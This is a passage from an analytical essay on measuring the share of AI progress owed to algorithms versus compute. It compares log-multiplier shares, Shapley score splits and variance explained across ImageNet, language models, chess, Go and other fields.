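
Another problem with comparing fields is that researchers use "share" for three different quantities, and a change of scale affects each differently.

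### Three quantities called a share

The log-multiplier share, ln *m* / (ln *m* + ln *g*), is the algorithmic share used so far. It is the fraction of the log growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms. Transforming the score can change this share only if part of the old method's curve is a guess.

The score split divides the gain in the score itself between compute and algorithms. If accuracy rose by 30 points, 18 might come from compute and 12 from algorithms. A transform such as the logit can change these shares, because ten points near the top of the scale span more logits than ten points in the middle.

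Variance explained, or *R*², comes from a line fitted through the scores of many systems:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

*R*² is calculated from these vertical distances, so transforming the scores can change it too. It measures how closely the systems follow the line, not how much of their progress compute caused.

Mertens and colleagues' regression on language models gives all three quantities for the same data. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of their sample, training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Methods that spread to all developers had a multiplier of 7.5 over the same period, so their log-multiplier share is 19%. They contributed 0.7 of the 2.5 logits gained, which is 28% of the score split. But they explain only 3% to 10% of the variation in scores, depending on which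 models are in the sample. All three calculations use logits, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the differences between them.

### The log-multiplier share on an extrapolated curve

In the earlier example, an old method scored 60% with 1 unit of compute and 70% with 10. The estimated compute it would need to reach 90% was 1,000 units when extrapolated in raw accuracy, 11,400 in logits and 66,000 in log error. The table shows the algorithmic shares for three new systems, calculated from these estimates and the ones for 75% and 99%.

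| New system | Raw accuracy | Logit | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% with 10 units | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| 90% with 100 units | 33% | 51% | 58% |
| 99% with 100 units | 49% | 79% | 84% |

In the first row, the extrapolation extends only a little past the last measurement, and the three shares nearly agree. In the second, the algorithmic share ranges from a third to more than half, depending on the scale. In the third, the multipliers range from about 80 to 67 billion, but the shares differ by only 35 percentage points.

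The share also depends on how much compute helps in each field. In their survey of deep learning, Thompson and colleagues estimated that compute grew as the ninth power of performance for ImageNet, but as roughly the 50th power for object detection and machine translation. Suppose that compute grows tenfold in each field, and that a better method also cuts the error by a tenth at any given level of compute. The multiplier is 2.6 for ImageNet and 194 for a field with a power of 50, so the algorithmic shares are 29% and 70% respectively. The better method makes the same difference to users in both fields, but its share is larger in the second because extra compute reduces the error so little there.

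### Splitting the ImageNet gain in points and in log odds

Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted model of ImageNet accuracy to divide the gain between pairs of classifiers into parts due to algorithms, compute and data. They did this first in raw accuracy and then in log odds (logits).

They divided the total among the factors using Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total when the factors are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order. With three factors there are six orders.

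| Systems compared | Algorithmic share, raw accuracy | Algorithmic share, log odds |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 39.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 32.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 24.0% |

Across the eleven pairs compared, changing the scale never moved the algorithmic share by more than 1.4 percentage points. The share ranged from about 25% to 71% depending on which systems were compared. Algorithms account for the largest share of the early gains, and compute and data account for more of the later ones.

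The published tables contain a few mistakes. They list a 23.7-point fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50, although the other rows imply about 13.8. The shares in two rows of the log-odds table add up to 98.6% and 103.1%, too far from 100% for rounding to explain. The algorithmic shares in those rows match a separate breakdown in the paper, so the mistakes are probably in the compute or data columns.

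### Why the ImageNet split barely moved

The main reason is that Shapley values average each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors can be added. Suppose a system starts at 50% accuracy, compute adds 1 logit and algorithms add 3. The final accuracy is 98.2%, a gain of 48.2 points. Adding compute first raises accuracy from 50% to 73.1%, while adding it after algorithms raises accuracy only from 95.3% to 98.2%.

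| Calculation | Compute's share of the gain |
|---|---|
| In points, compute first | 48% |
| In points, compute last | 6% |
| In points, average of the two orders | 27% |
| In logits, any order | 25% |

The factor added last is measured on the flat part of the curve, where scores rise little. Averaging over the orders measures each factor on both the steep and flat parts, so most of the distortion cancels. An analyst who used one fixed order could get an algorithmic share of either 6% or 48% for the same system, depending on the order. This difference is much larger than the one between points and logits.

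The cancellation gets worse closer to the ceiling. If algorithms added 8 logits instead of 3, final accuracy would be 99.99%, and compute's share would be 11% in logits but 23% in points. Averaging over the order in which the two factors are added brings their shares in points closer to equal, because whichever is added first can produce a large part of the possible gain.

ImageNet scores also stayed in a range where the logit scale stretches only moderately. AlexNet had a top-1 accuracy of about 63%, ResNet-50 about 77% and ViT-e about 91%. A one-point gain in accuracy is 1.3 times as large in logits at 77% as at 63%, and 2.8 times as large at 91%. In the worked case, it is 14 times as large at the end as at the start. The greater stretching at 91% fits with the larger shift for ViT-e than for ResNet-50.

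The test is narrow because Erdil and Besiroglu took both splits from the same fitted model, changing the units of the gain but not the curve. A different curve could have moved both splits together. The model's coefficients are also uncertain. The coefficient for yearly progress in using compute has a confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.212, and moving from the lower end to the higher would change the algorithmic share by far more than 1.4 points. The result is good evidence that, for a given curve, the choice between points and log odds doesn't matter much for ImageNet. It doesn't show that a log-multiplier share is reliable when it depends on an extrapolation.

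### Variance explained in five fields

The widest comparison between fields measures how much of the variance in results compute explains. Thompson and colleagues fitted lines relating compute to results in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. They fitted each line twice, once to the score and once to its logarithm. The weather score was the average error in US temperature forecasts, and the oil score was the success rate of exploratory offshore wells drilled by BP. The table shows the variance that compute doesn't explain.

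| Field | Score itself | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 51% | 37% |
| Oil drilling | 15% | 22% |
| Protein folding | 13% | 12% |
| Chess | 12% | 20% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 6% | 8% |
| Weather, seven days ahead | 27% | 27% |

Go has the most unexplained variation in both columns, but the gap between Go and chess falls from 39 points to 17, and chess and protein folding swap ranks.

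Thompson and colleagues come close to treating the first column as the share of progress owed to algorithms. They write that compute explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, and they give algorithms as one example of what explains the other 12% in chess. But elsewhere they say that compute's contribution implicitly includes the algorithms needed to exploit it.

That qualification is essential. Suppose chess computers get faster and chess software improves, both at a steady rate every year. Ratings then lie exactly on a straight line against log compute, and *R*² is 100%, however much of the gain came from software. If a tenfold increase in compute alone adds 100 rating points, one of the possibilities considered earlier for chess, software would account for 63% of the yearly gain even though no variation is left unexplained.

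*R*² also depends on the range of compute in the sample. If the chess programs had covered half as many orders of magnitude, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, the unexplained share of the variation would have been 35% instead of 12%. Go programs scatter around their line by about 396 points, compared with 180 for chess. Part of that scatter may be noise in the Go ratings, which come from players' ranks and handicaps.

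The protein-folding estimate is based on five systems, and an approximate 95% interval for the unexplained part runs from 1% to 92%. For chess, with 31 programs, the interval runs from 6% to 24%. These intervals are too wide for the swap in order between the two fields to be meaningful.

The oil figure also measures something different. Wells get harder to find as companies use up the easy sites, so Thompson and colleagues first removed the time trend, and compute explains 85% of the remaining variation. They estimate that ten times the compute adds 43 points to BP's success rate, and that the rate falls by 14 points a year if compute stays the same. BP's compute grew by about 70% a year, which would add only about 10 points a year. By these estimates, the success rate fell by about four points a year despite the extra compute, so there was no overall progress to divide into shares.

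### Why the logarithm isn't a test of the ceiling

Taking the logarithm of a score is also a poor way to test the effect of a ceiling. For a score such as GDT_TS, the logarithm stretches the bottom of the scale and compresses the top, whereas a logit stretches both ends. A rise from 90 to 95 is therefore smaller than a rise from 45 to 50 in logarithms, but larger in logits.

For chess and Go, the logarithm of Elo has no clear meaning, because Elo is already a logit of the expected score and its zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every predicted result unchanged, but it would change the logarithms and therefore the *R*² in the second column. The change from 12% to 20% in chess therefore depends partly on where the rating scale starts.

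Thompson and colleagues didn't run their comparison in logits, and no published study appears to have done so, either for theirs or for a similar comparison across such different fields. A logit would make sense for only two of their five measures, GDT_TS and BP's success rate. Chess and Go don't need it, and temperature error has a minimum but no maximum. GDT_TS would be easy to convert, but five systems would still be too few. BP's success rate is harder to convert because some of the detrended rates exceed 100% and so have no logit. Anyone redoing the analysis would have to convert the original rates and then include the time trend in the regression.

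### Comparisons within language models

The closest thing to a comparison across fields on the logit scale comes from language models. Mertens and colleagues repeated their MMLU-Pro analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, they attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute at the start of the sample and 88% at the end. On MATH Level 5, compute's share falls from 75% to 73%. Shared methods have a multiplier of 11 on MATH Level 5 and 7.5 on MMLU-Pro.

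These percentages divide up a single model's score, so they depend on where the count starts. The change between two models doesn't depend on that starting point. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute added 2.9 logits, shared methods 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3. The remaining difference, which compute, date and developer don't explain, was −1.3 logits, so compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. The estimate relies on third-party guesses about GPT-4.5's size and training data, but compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models with such guesses.

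They work in log odds because they argue that splitting raw scores would bias the attribution. A Shapley split computed from their rounded contributions gives compute 112% of the gain in log odds and 103% in points, so the conclusion is the same on both scales. With a single fixed order in points, compute's share can be anywhere from 75% to 112% depending on the order chosen, so the order again matters more than the scale.

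In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, using the price of running a model on the whole benchmark instead of its training compute. They covered three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), SWE-bench Verified, and a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics competition). For each, they used a regression to estimate how fast the logit of the score rose each year, then repeated it with the price held fixed. The table shows how much of the yearly trend disappears when the price is fixed. The first column of results covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

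| Benchmark | Best value for money | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 48% | 39% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19% | 2% |
| Mock AIME | 15% | 23% |

Higher spending is associated with a much larger share of the progress on GPQA-Diamond than on SWE-bench or the mock AIME, whichever models are included. Which of the other two has the larger share depends on the sample, and the SWE-bench result in the first column rests on 13 data points. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that set a new record score, holding the price fixed made no difference on GPQA-Diamond (seven models) and made progress look faster on the mock AIME (five models).

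Price is a rough stand-in for compute, since it also reflects profit margins and the cost of hardware. The results are reported only in logits, not raw scores, so they don't show what a change of scale would do. They do show that, even on one scale, the share of progress associated with higher spending can differ by a factor of three between tests of the same kind of system. A single share for "language models" hides that difference, and there is little reason to expect a single share for a whole field, such as biology or games, to be more stable.

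### The choice of reference method

All the shares so far also depend on which old method is the reference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues show that this choice alone can determine whether there was any algorithmic progress.

The multiplier for their series of mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year against the LSTM but stays at 2 against an ordinary transformer. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend they cite for notable models, the algorithmic share of yearly progress is 26% when measured against the LSTM and zero when measured against the transformer.

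The difference arises because the two old methods improve at different rates as compute grows. In the experiments, the LSTM's loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −0.067, and the transformer's as compute to the power −0.093, so more compute widens the transformer's lead even without new ideas. Someone who still uses LSTMs would therefore find each new model in the series a bigger improvement on what they have, while someone who already uses ordinary transformers would get the same factor of 2 every year.

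No transform of the score can reconcile 63% with zero, because each is right for its own reference. Both figures are extrapolations, though, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the much larger models of 2023 and beyond. They estimate a total multiplier of 3,360 over the LSTM by 2023. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, and the curves stay fixed at the low end of the measured range, the multiplier ranges from 485 to about 36,000. With seven orders of magnitude of growth in compute, the algorithmic share is 33% for the central estimate and 28% to 39% for that range.

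Log-multipliers also have a version of the order problem. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured the gain from each. Multiplying these gains together, including the step from the LSTM, predicts a total of 21.7, but the measured total is 7.9. They compare removing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit. If compute grew tenfold over the same period, the algorithmic share would be 57% with the predicted multiplier and 47% with the measured one. That ten-point error is larger than any shift in the ImageNet test and would occur on every scale.

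### Cross-domain claims that hold up

The safest comparisons use fields where people have run old methods on new computers or new methods on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one such comparison by Koch and colleagues on linear programming, which finds the best plan under certain limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. In mixed-integer programming, some of the answers must also be whole numbers. The score there is the time taken to solve a problem, so no ceiling affects the comparison. The table compares those results with two from earlier.

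| Field | Multiplier | Growth in compute | Algorithmic share | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 42% | 1.1 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | about 50 | 20 | 57% | 1.2 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 32 | 8 | 62.5% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, 2012–2018 | 25 | 300,000 | 20% | 1.7 |

Algorithms made a substantial contribution in all four, and changing the scale can't alter that. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, also cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, similarly found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware across six fields, including factoring and physics simulations. That is a share of between a third and a half.

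The ranking of the shares is much less informative. ImageNet has the lowest share in the table but the fastest algorithmic progress. Its share is low because compute grew so much, and the figure of 300,000 is for the largest training runs in all of AI, not for image classifiers. The low share is therefore poor evidence that vision owes less to algorithms than chess does. The share can also vary as much within one field as between fields. Adamczewski found that hardware was about twice as important as software in the history of chess, which implies an algorithmic share of about a third, roughly half the figure for Stockfish.

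Measuring in log odds instead of points does not change the conclusion that algorithms and compute were about equally important for image classification, or that compute contributed more than shared methods did for the best language models. Both conclusions depend on fitted curves, and the second also depends on uncertain estimates of compute.

The claim that compute accounts for 49% to 94% of progress in five fields is unsupported because those figures are variance explained, not shares of progress. For the same reason, Go's large unexplained variation doesn't show that algorithms did more for Go than for chess. Answering the question directly would require running an old Go program with enough extra compute to match a recent one, as Hippke did with Stockfish. For protein folding, nobody has published even the first step, which is to plot AlphaFold 1's scores at several levels of training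 compute, so any ranking that includes protein folding is a guess.
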